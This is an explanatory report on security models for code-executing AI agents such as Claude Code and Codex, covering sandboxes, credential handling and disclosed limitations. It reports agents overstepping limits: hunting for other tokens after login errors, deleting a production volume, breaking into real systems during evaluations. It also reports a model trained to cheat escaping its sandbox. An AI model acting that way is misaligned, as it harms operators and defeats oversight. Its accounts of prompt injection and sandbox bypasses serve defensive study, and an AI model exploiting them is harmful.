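# Security models and disclosure of limitations for AI agents that execute code

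## What a code-executing agent is and what its security model must cover

A code-executing agent is a language model that runs commands and programs through a tool, reads the results and decides what to do next. Developers use such agents to fix bugs, write tests, update dependencies and repair failed builds. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known examples, and both work on a developer's own machine. Companies also run agents on servers, inside the automated pipelines that build, test and release software, often with nobody watching.

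An agent with this much access can do damage, and no current design rules that out. Whoever deploys one therefore needs to know what it can access, what controls restrict it, and when those controls fail. Suppliers know more about this than their customers do, but they don't know everything. Suppliers, regulators and the businesses that use agents need to work out how much suppliers should disclose and whether disclosure makes deployments safer.

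### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, breaks down how the model and harness work together in Codex into roughly these steps:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
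2. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command.
3. If the model asked for a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

A single request from the user can set off hundreds of these cycles.

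Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) give a notation for the loop in *Authority Is Not a String*. The model reads the context *ctx*, which is everything in the conversation so far, and proposes a tool *t* with arguments **a**, written (*t*, **a**). The harness executes the proposal, obtains an observation *o*, and adds it to the context, which becomes *ctx · o*. Only the harness performs actions, so it is a natural place to refuse them. Because *o* enters the same context as the user's request, the output of one command can shape the next proposal.

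When a chatbot only suggests code, a person has to copy and run it, and may read it first. An agent runs the code itself, with no person involved unless the harness asks for approval before each command. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that manipulating an agent leads to a bad action rather than just a bad answer, as it would with a chatbot.

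How much harm an action can do depends on the agent's privileges, which are usually the same as the user's. Bouras and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and executing. Executing is by far the broadest, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) contrasts this broad access with a principle that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, under which every program should have only the privileges its job requires and no access by default. Coding agents routinely reverse that default by inheriting the files, credentials and network access of whoever installed them.

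A list of permitted commands is not enough to secure an agent that executes code. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, these agents run arbitrary code by design, because they have to run the code they write to find out whether it works. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but if the command launches other programs, the harness can't see or control what they do. NVIDIA therefore recommends limits that the operating system enforces on every process. A sandbox provides such limits by restricting the files, network addresses and system functions that a program can reach.

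### Security models and trust boundaries

The vendor is the organisation that supplies the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and deploys it and bears the consequences. One company can be both. A developer who installs Claude Code on a laptop is also an operator.

A security model is a statement of what is protected, from whom, by which controls, and under which assumptions. A statement that omits any of these is hard to use. For example, "The agent runs in a sandbox" names a control, but an operator can't tell from it whether the sandbox protects the company's passwords or only the vendor's servers.

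The trust boundary separates what a system relies on from what it must treat as possibly hostile. For a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues trust the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository (the project's store of source files) or from command output as untrusted, including configuration files that any contributor can change. The model reads both kinds of text in one stream, which complicates this separation.

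Prompt injection is text that appears in material the agent reads and redirects it from the user's task. Anthropic told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it. Security researchers call this general pattern a "confused deputy". Here, the harness holds the user's privileges, and a model under someone else's influence chooses what they are used on.

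A security model must also cover residual risk, the risk that remains when the controls work as designed. NVIDIA's guidance requires three controls: limits on where a program can send data (egress controls), a block on writing files outside the project folder, and a block on changing the agent's own configuration. It then lists the risks these controls leave open, including flaws in the operating system's kernel, secrets that the agent can still read, and approvals that a product remembers and wrongly reuses.

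### An example: the build-repair agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that repairs failed builds. The agent reads issue reports, which anyone on the internet can file. It edits the repository, installs packages and runs tests. Its environment also contains a deployment token, a credential that lets anyone who has it release software to the company's live servers.

An agent that repairs reported problems works from descriptions written by strangers, whereas in a developer's own session the request comes from a trusted source. The operator's standing instruction ("repair what the reports describe") is trustworthy, but following it means relying on untrusted text to decide what to do. The packages the agent installs and the test output it reads are also untrusted.

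The token makes this much worse. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated builds, everything in a job usually shares one trust domain, and credentials sit in environment variables and configuration files that all processes can see. Any command the build-repair agent runs, or any package it installs, could therefore read the token.

GitHub built a different arrangement for its own pipeline agents, and it is a fairly complete security model in the sense above. It protects credentials and repository contents from the agent itself, which GitHub assumes will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container (an isolated compartment for programs) without secrets, while separate trusted containers hold the credentials and make the authenticated connections. The agent also can't change anything on GitHub directly.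 A buffer holds its proposed changes until the agent exits, and automatic checks then filter them. An operator can, for instance, cap a run at three pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The design relies on the virtual machine and the trusted containers staying secure. GitHub acknowledges that an agent could still alter repository data or use its tools in unintended ways, so the system logs activity at every trust boundary.

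The build-repair agent has none of this. It also does not follow official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to critical systems.

### Four causes of dangerous action

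Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* introduces a feature in which a classifier takes over approvals from the user. Its threat model lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error during a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. If a test service rejected its login, the build-repair agent could do the same, find a working deployment token, and change the live system while trying to repair the tests.

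Something similar happened to the company PocketOS in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, as reported in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, an agent in the Cursor code editor was doing routine work in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when its credentials failed to match. The agent found a token in a completely different place and deleted a data volume at the cloud provider Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full.

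In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. The build-repair agent might reset a database before a test run because its name suggests a test database, when it actually holds customers' orders. Neither case involves an attacker, and the agent has permission for every command. Anthropic argued to NIST that existing frameworks don't cover such failures because they define a security incident as something done "without lawful authority". All seven sample incidents in NIST's incident-response guide begin with an attacker. An operator who bases a security model on those examples will protect the system from outsiders but not from the agent's own mistakes.

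A real case of prompt injection involved an agent very similar to the build-repair agent. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up an automated workflow in which a Claude-based agent with shell access read incoming issues, which any GitHub user could file. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that text in an issue could redirect the agent, and concludes that such a setup amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access. The workflow had few permissions of its own, but it shared infrastructure with the release process, which created a route to the publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised party used an exposed publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which remained the current version for about eight hours. The alteration only installed another, harmless program.

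An injected report could target the build-repair agent's token, and an operator can prevent this by removing the token. An injected change to the source code is harder to stop because, as Bouras and colleagues point out, a malicious edit may target an ordinary file, and a repair agent has to be able to edit ordinary files.

In the auto mode post, a misaligned model is one that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. On 31 August 2026, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in three of the incidents a misconfigured test environment had left the internet open. Anthropic blamed its operational security and two alignment problems.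 The first was motivated reasoning, as the models' instructions described the environment as simulated and the models may have explained away evidence that it was real. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The models were trying to finish the exercise they had been set, which looks more like extreme overeagerness than a goal of their own, though the two causes are probably less distinct than the list suggests. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to succeed at its task, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A build-repair agent with such a disposition, if judged by whether the tests pass, might disable the failing test or use the deployment token to tamper with whatever reports the result.

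The list omits risks that come through the user. Anthropic's later post, *How we contain Claude across products*, groups risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. It describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid credential theft among routine steps. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. A maintainer who pastes a stranger's suggested fix into the build-repair agent's instructions creates the same risk.

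Some controls prevent harm regardless of why an agent might cause it. If a deployment token never enters the agent's environment, the agent can't leak or misuse it, whether the agent is overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. A filter that looks for injected instructions addresses only hijacking, so it won't stop an agent from resetting a database by mistake.

### Three things an operator may not know

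A design limit is something the controls were never meant to cover. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools users connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging outside services into agents, have to enforce their own guardrails. Bouras and colleagues' system checks each tool call against a list of permissions, but they note that permission to run the tests also allows any repository code the tests load to run. A patch won't remove a design limit, so the operator of the build-repair agent has to plan around it, for example by running the tests where there is no token to steal.

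An unpatched flaw is a departure from the design that someone has found but nobody has fixed. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness in Cline's workflow on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan went public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Operators can switch off an agent with an unpatched flaw or cut its access, but only if they know about the flaw. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed may also help attackers, which is a reason to delay, although in this case publication prompted the fix.

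When a property is untested, the vendor may know as little about it as the operator. An example is how often the build-repair agent would obey an instruction planted in an issue report. Anthropic told NIST that the field lacks tools to assess how secure a given system is, and that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, in settings that don't resemble real deployments. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) also finds earlier comparisons of coding agents limited. One covered three agents, another covered eleven whose source code was open to inspection, and closed products were underrepresented.

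An untested assumption can become a known flaw. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to approved addresses, which necessarily included Anthropic's own. Its designers assumed this was safe. An outside report then showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic's address. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting any request that did not carry the session's own credential. Something similar happened to Cline after 9 February. Cline believed it had revoked its publishing token, and a management page showed no active tokens, but it had deleted the wrong one.

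## Claude Code's sandbox and its published limits

Claude Code has a sandbox that can confine the shell commands its model runs. Anthropic publishes a documentation page on how the sandbox works, how to configure it and where it falls short. Readers can compare copies of the page from October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 to see how Anthropic described the sandbox over a year.

Anthropic built the sandbox partly because people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that the sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. Prompts fell because commands can run inside the sandbox without approval. A gap in the sandbox therefore matters more than it would if someone were also checking each command.

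### How the operating system confines a command

Suppose the build-repair agent runs `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages and may run scripts that come with them. With the sandbox on, Anthropic's current page describes roughly this sequence:

1. The harness starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program its own limited view of the machine.
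2. Every program that the command starts inherits the restrictions, so an install script can't write anywhere that npm itself couldn't.
3. The operating system removes the direct route to the network. On Linux the command runs in a separate network compartment with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to a proxy, an intermediary program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.
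4. Environment variables point the command to the proxy, which compares the hostname the command asks for with lists of allowed and denied domains.
5. If the host is on neither list, the command waits for a decision. In an ordinary session, the developer gets a prompt.

Programs that a command launches inherit its sandbox restrictions, which addresses the problem NVIDIA raised about them. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a connection as it happens, so it doesn't need to analyze the command.

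Programs can connect to the network only through the proxy, and they have to be set up to use it. Common tools such as npm and curl read the environment variables that specify the proxy. Most database drivers don't read them, so they can't connect even to an approved host.

Anthropic has argued since the launch that file limits and network limits are each weak without the other. An agent with only file limits can read a developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and send the keys anywhere. With only network limits, it can alter a file that an unconfined program will later run, and reach the network through that program. The current page describes a similar risk for operators who switch off the file limits, since a command could rewrite shell startup files or Claude Code's own settings to widen its access on the next run.

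### What the defaults allow

The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. When it's on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Even in those directories, the sandbox protects files that could be used to loosen it, including Claude Code's settings and the scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. Write permissions can't override this protection, but turning off the file limits entirely removes it.

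Reading is much less restricted. By default a command can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, and Anthropic now states that the readable files include credential files. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187*, from June 2026, describe a new setting that hides credential files and secret environment variables from sandboxed commands, but there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so the operator has to name each one. Anthropic's deployment guide lists likely places, including `.env` files, cloud credentials and package-registry tokens, some of which are often inside the project folder.

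Because reading is so open, the network limit does most of the work of keeping secrets in. It starts strict, with no approved domains.

The sandbox's restrictions apply only to shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool. The sandbox's list of approved domains doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages either. Local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands Claude Code triggers automatically at set points. When the agent uses the computer's screen and applications, it works on the real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application.

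### Failing open and failing closed

Claude Code's sandbox fails open at startup by default, meaning that if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Code shows a warning first, but the matching sentence on the current page doesn't mention the warning. A developer at a laptop might notice a warning anyway, but in an unattended build it would probably go unread in a log. Operators can make the sandbox fail closed by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true, which makes Claude Code exit instead of running commands unsandboxed.

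Commands can also run outside the sandbox after it has started. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may analyse the failure and retry the command unsandboxed. On the May 2026 page, a retry needed the user's permission. Now approval depends on the permission mode. A person decides in manual mode, a classifier decides in auto mode, and in `bypassPermissions` mode the retry runs without approval. If the developer has already written a rule approving a command, that rule also approves its retry outside the sandbox, with no prompt.

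Anthropic described this weakness directly in its May 2026 post on containment. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command unsandboxed. Operators can prevent commands from being retried outside the sandbox by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

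The network filter has a similar exception in `bypassPermissions` mode, where the proxy lets commands reach hosts that nobody has approved unless the operator has separately locked the list of domains. A developer who chooses that mode to avoid prompts may not expect it to open the network too.

Anthropic chose differently for the sandbox runtime, the open-source package that underlies the feature and can also wrap the whole Claude Code process. Anthropic says the runtime won't start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. With no settings file, it starts but blocks the network and allows writing only to a few built-in paths. However, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a since-patched bug that left the network limit unenforced when a policy allowed no domains, which should have been the strictest policy.

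### The security limitations, item by item

Anthropic introduces the current list by stating that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

The first limitation listed concerns encrypted traffic. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt connections, so it can check the hostname a program requests but not the data the program sends. The program supplies that hostname, so Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list of allowed domains, for instance through domain fronting, which disguises a connection's real destination. Operators can substitute their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but they then have to handle the filtering too, because Claude Code's domain lists and prompts no longer apply to traffic through that proxy.

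Approving a broad domain can let data leak even if the proxy identifies every destination correctly. Anthropic's example is github.com, where an agent can fetch code but also send data out. After the Claude Cowork flaw, in which files leaked through Anthropic's own approved address, Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list of approved domains is better understood as a "capability grant", which permits everything that anyone can do at that domain.

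Programs on the same machine can communicate through Unix sockets, some of which give access to powerful programs. For example, a command that can access the socket of Docker, which manages containers, effectively controls the host machine. Anthropic presents this as a danger of one setting, `allowUnixSockets`. On Linux, however, the sandbox can block these sockets only if the operator has installed an optional filter. This requirement appears in the setup instructions but not in the limitations list, so someone who reads only the list might assume that the default is safe.

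An operator can also grant write access too broadly. If commands can write to a directory that holds programs or shell startup files, a sandboxed command can leave code there that another user or process may later run outside the sandbox.

The weaker nested mode matters mainly for build systems, which often run jobs inside containers. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap can't set up its own view of the running processes, so sandboxed commands fail. The `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting lets them run by reusing the container's view, which exposes information about other processes. Anthropic writes that this "considerably weakens security" and should only be used where something else already provides the isolation.

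Apple Events, the newest item, are messages that Mac applications use to control one another. The sandbox blocks them by default. On 17 June 2026, Anthropic added a setting that allows them, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.179 to v2.1.181 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic now warns that the setting removes the isolation of running code, because a sandboxed command can then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

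The list omits a limit that Anthropic states in its deployment guide. Sandboxed processes share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let a command escape. For anyone who can't accept that risk, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine or gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel. The risk belongs on the main list because no setting on the sandboxing page removes it.

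### What changed between October 2025 and October 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic's limitations list already covered everything except Apple Events. Most of the limitations Anthropic admitted later involve things that the first version of the page didn't discuss.

| Subject | October 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network filter | Doesn't inspect traffic; a bypass may be possible in some cases | Explains that encrypted contents go unexamined and why a bypass may work | Adds an experimental decryption setting, which doesn't filter content |
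| Sandbox can't start | Not mentioned | Warning, then commands run unsandboxed | Commands run unsandboxed |
| Retry outside the sandbox | Not mentioned | Needs the user's permission | Approval depends on the mode and existing rules |
| Tools outside the sandbox | Not mentioned | File tools and computer use | Adds web tools, local protocol servers, hooks and other helper processes |
| Reading credentials | Reads allowed across most of the computer | Same | States that this includes credential files |
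| "Security benefits" section | Present | Present | Absent |

A newly disclosed limit isn't always a new weakness. The first page called the feature the "sandboxed bash tool", so an expert reader could have inferred that other tools ran outside it. The warning about Apple Events, however, followed a new setting that created the exposure.

The last row of the table matters most for whether an operator could have trusted the page. At the end of May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* still said that "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure" even after a successful prompt injection. Its list of network protections included "Cannot exfiltrate data to attacker-controlled servers". Further down, the same page warned that allowing broad domains could let data leave and that code might bypass the filter.

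As written, these statements contradict each other. The claim that a command "cannot contact any domains not explicitly allowed" conflicts with the warning about the filter, which concerns domains that were not allowed, even if the promise is meant only for operators who approve only trustworthy domains. The Cowork flaw also showed that data can still reach an attacker through a trustworthy domain. Anthropic published its account of that flaw on 25 May 2026, while the promise was still on the documentation page.

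In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" and that file limits ensure Claude can only access or modify specific directories. According to the documentation from the same period, however, commands could read most of the computer. An operator who read only the launch post would have had little reason to move credentials off the machine.

Anthropic removed the benefits section sometime between late May and October 2026. Its companion page now states that any setup with network access can still leak data the agent can read. The revised account is more accurate but much longer, and some of the facts that matter most to an operator are in passages about setup or permission modes.

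There is slight evidence that publishing a limit doesn't by itself correct people's assumptions. In August 2026 the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* told users that the most common mistake was to assume the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Anthropic had documented since at least May that it doesn't. The university gives no figures, so this is an IT department's impression and doesn't show how widespread the mistake is.

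### The build-repair agent under these defaults

The sandbox is off by default. Suppose the operator of the build-repair agent turns it on, lets sandboxed commands run without prompts, and approves the two domains the job needs, GitHub and a package registry. All other settings stay at their defaults, and the agent runs on a Linux build server where bubblewrap works.

As long as commands stay inside it, the sandbox should stop these actions:

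- An installed package tries to change system programs or the startup files in the user's home directory.
- A command tries to rewrite Claude Code's settings or plant a script for git to run later.
- A test tries to send data directly to a server that nobody has approved.
- The agent mistakes the customers' database for a test database and tries to reset it over the network. Most database drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox, so this honest mistake would probably fail too.

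It does not stop these:

- A command or an installed package reads the deployment token from an environment variable or a file.
- The token leaves through GitHub or the package registry.
- The agent uses the token to release software, if the release service is at an approved domain.
- The agent deletes or sabotages source code in the working directory.
- Text in an issue report redirects the model, which can then act through the file tools or any connected server, outside the sandbox.

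The first list also depends on someone being there to answer prompts, and the build-repair agent usually runs alone. If the operator uses `bypassPermissions` to keep prompts from stopping the agent, commands can reach unapproved servers, and the agent can retry the database reset outside the sandbox without asking. Anthropic warns that the sandbox for shell commands alone is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs". It tells operators who skip prompts to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

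The repository's settings file can also exempt commands from the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can't edit that file, but a contributor can propose a change to it. The operator can close this gap by disabling unsandboxed retries through centrally managed settings or on the command line, which in recent versions also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox. Together with `failIfUnavailable` and a locked list of domains, this gives the operator a sandbox that mostly fails closed.

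The token still needs separate protection, and Anthropic offers two ways to protect it from sandboxed commands. An operator can deny access, which removes the variable before each command runs, or mask the token, which gives the command a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real value on requests to approved hosts. Masking prevents a command from copying the token, but the command's requests still authenticate, so an overeager agent could still release software with it. Denying access prevents sandboxed commands from either copying or using the token. Hooks and connected servers run outside the sandbox, so they may still have the token unless the operator keeps it off the build machine.

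## OpenAI's Codex: offline execution, removed secrets and stronger isolation

Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, keeps credentials away from the agent by splitting each task into two phases. Setup scripts run first, with network access and the operator's secrets. The service then removes the secrets, and the model starts work offline. Codex also runs on developers' own machines, without a separate setup phase, and there a sandbox provides most of the protection.

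### How a cloud task runs

This sequence comes from OpenAI's *Cloud environments* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as they stood in the first half of 2026:

1. OpenAI starts a container that holds a copy of the repository.
2. Setup scripts install the project's dependencies. They have full internet access and can read the secrets that the operator has stored for this environment.
3. The service removes the secrets.
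4. The model starts running commands, offline unless the operator has enabled internet access.
5. When the model finishes, the user sees its answer and the lines it changed, and can open a pull request.

Codex removes secrets before the model reads an issue report, so the agent can't misuse them, whether it has been hijacked or simply goes beyond its task. Claude Code instead requires the operator to name each credential that sandboxed commands shouldn't see.

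Codex removes only the values that the operator stores as secrets. Ordinary environment variables stay available for the whole task. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user whose agent needed API keys considered listing them as ordinary variables or having the setup script copy them from the secrets into the environment, either of which would give the agent access to the keys again.

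A secret can also survive in a file, because removing secrets from the environment, as OpenAI describes, wouldn't necessarily delete copies that a setup script has written to disk. In another forum thread, *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user whose project depended on private repositories wanted the setup script to put a GitHub token into git's configuration. Git saves that configuration in a file, so the token would probably still be there when the model started. Codex also caches the container's state after setup for up to 12 hours. On business and enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares that cache, so a leftover token could end up in a colleague's task.

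### What the build-repair agent gains and loses

The build-repair agent's operator has no reason to give Codex cloud the deployment token, because nothing in setup needs it. A more likely secret is a token for downloading the company's private packages. If the operator stores that token as a secret, leaves no copy in a file and keeps the other defaults, the design should stop these leaks and accidents:

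- Hidden instructions in an issue report direct the agent to send source code or the package token to a stranger.
- A dependency searches for credentials when the tests load it.
- The agent hits a login error and looks for another account to use.
- The agent mistakes the customers' database for a test database and tries to reset it over the network.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also gives an example of what can go wrong when the agent is online. Hidden instructions in an issue report lead Codex to send part of the repository's history to an outside server.

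Setup has much less protection. A malicious package that runs during installation can read the package token and send it anywhere, without any prompt injection. The agent could also cause this indirectly by adding a harmful dependency that a reviewer approves and a later setup installs. Sabotage in ordinary source files also reaches the reviewer with the rest of the agent's changes.

Working offline prevents the agent from making or testing some repairs. If a fix needs a package version that setup didn't install, the agent can change the version number but can't download the package to test it. A user in the *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection* thread explained that Go's command for downloading dependencies fails during a task for this reason. The agent also can't fetch a private repository, run tests against a live service or reproduce a fault that only occurs online.

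An operator who needs those tasks can enable internet access and restrict it by domain. OpenAI's preset list for dependencies has about 70 domains, including github.com and several package registries where anyone can publish. Allowing these domains creates the same risk of leaks as in Claude Code. Operators can also limit the agent to request methods meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but even a read request sends some text to the server.

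For developers who host the agent's environment themselves, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a credential broker, a program outside the environment that adds the credential to approved requests. As with masking in Claude Code, the agent can still use the access the credential gives. OpenAI also warns that fetching a secret from a secure store doesn't help if the operator then puts it in the environment, where code written by the agent can read it.

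OpenAI launched a new Codex Cloud in October 2026, so some of these details may no longer apply. Tailscale, whose software connects machines into private networks, reported that tasks in the new service can join such a network and use a company's internal services. Under Tailscale's default access rules, Codex could reach nearly everything on that network. Tailscale advises tagging the agent's machines and writing narrower rules for the tag. Without such rules, a build-repair agent on the company network could damage internal systems even if it had no access to the public internet.

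### Codex on a developer's machine

Codex turns its local sandbox on by default, whereas Claude Code leaves its sandbox off. Both products use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex's default settings for a version-controlled project are fairly strict:

- Commands can write only to the workspace, which means the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`.
- Commands have no network access.
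- Inside the workspace, `.git` stays read-only, and so do `.codex` and `.agents` if those folders exist. They hold version history and settings that could affect later runs.
- Web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages.

Codex asks for approval when a task needs more than this, unless the user has turned approval prompts off or handed them to a reviewing model. In a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode.

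Cached search makes it harder for a stranger to publish a web page and have the agent read it immediately. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, since the index contains pages that strangers wrote. Switching to full access, which removes the sandbox, also changes web search to live results by default.

As in Claude Code, commands can read most of the computer's files. An operator can make particular files unreadable, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests doing this for local secrets. Otherwise, secrets stay on the machine mainly because commands are offline. Turning on `network_access` gives commands unrestricted internet access. Domain rules apply only if the operator also turns on a separate feature, `network_proxy`, which is off by default. An operator who wants to allow a single package registry could easily turn on `network_access` and miss `network_proxy`.

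Domain rules also depend on name resolution, the lookup that turns a hostname into a numerical address. Before allowing a hostname, Codex looks it up and blocks it if the lookup fails or returns a private address. This guards against DNS rebinding, an attack in which a hostname that passed the check later resolves to a different address, perhaps inside the company's network. OpenAI calls the check "best-effort" and says it reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because Codex doesn't force the connection to use the address it checked. Operators who expect hostile name servers need another network control below Codex, such as a firewall.

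The sandbox doesn't cover Model Context Protocol servers by default, but operators can confine them separately. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives this as an example use of the `codex sandbox` command.

When a sandbox isn't available, people may run the agent without one. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users once had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving Codex full access. Codex's Linux sandbox, like Claude Code's, may not work inside a container. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with full access.

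OpenAI warns that when this arrangement is used in a development container, which packages a project's tools, a malicious project can send out anything available inside the container, including Codex's own login credentials. OpenAI therefore says to use the arrangement only with trusted repositories. The build-repair agent doesn't meet that condition, even if the company owns the repository, because it works from strangers' reports and installs strangers' packages. OpenAI's example container includes a firewall that allows only listed destinations, but OpenAI describes it as a starting point that needs its own protection against rebinding.

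OpenAI's engineers work under some additional restrictions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that administrators forbid full-access mode, allow only cached search and require approval for unfamiliar domains. The company relaxes other limits, letting Codex connect to services on the same machine and run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval. Operators unsure where to start could reasonably copy the ban on full access.

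### Sharing a kernel or having a separate one

Process sandboxes and containers both rely on the host's kernel, so code could escape from either through a kernel flaw, a risk Anthropic acknowledges for Claude Code's sandbox. A process sandbox restricts an ordinary program, while a container also gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that separates it from the host. MicroVMs are virtual machines with most features removed so that they start quickly.

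*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares the start-up times of several designs. Wang and Zheng measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other times are rough guides.

| Isolation | Kernel | What the operator has to trust | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (process sandbox) | Host's | Host kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap or Firejail (process sandboxes) | Host's | Host kernel and the launcher | 30 ms |
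| Docker without administrator rights (container) | Host's | Host kernel and Docker | 300 ms |
| gVisor | Its own, running as an ordinary program | gVisor and the parts of the host kernel it uses | 200 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | Its own | Virtual machine monitor, host kernel and hardware | 100 ms |

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so these delays add up if every command gets a new sandbox. They matter much less if the agent uses one virtual machine for a whole task.

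Sandlock, published in May 2026, is a Linux sandbox for code that agents run on developers' machines. Its threat model assumes that an attacker may have influenced the code or the data it reads. The host's kernel, Sandlock's supervising process and the software that runs the agent all have to be trustworthy. Wang and Zheng declare four things out of scope:

- flaws in the kernel
- side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing
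- local attackers who already have special privileges
- deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources

Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular address. If Sandlock can't make one of these decisions safely, it denies the operation. It also won't start on a version of Linux that lacks the features it needs, whereas Claude Code by default continues without its sandbox.

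A program that uses Sandlock can apply the two-phase idea to individual commands. It can detect when installation ends and the tests begin, then withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Sandlock also avoids DNS rebinding by looking up each approved hostname once, at the start, and keeping that address, but operators have to name every host because Sandlock doesn't support wildcards.

In Wang and Zheng's tests on a single Linux computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start-up and made no measurable difference to the throughput of Redis, a database. Under Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its normal throughput. Sandlock was slower when its supervisor had to handle each network message. The median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is still tiny compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Sandlock also passed all ten checks of whether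 it enforced its rules, but these were its own developers' simple tests of allowed and forbidden actions, so they are weak evidence of how it would withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

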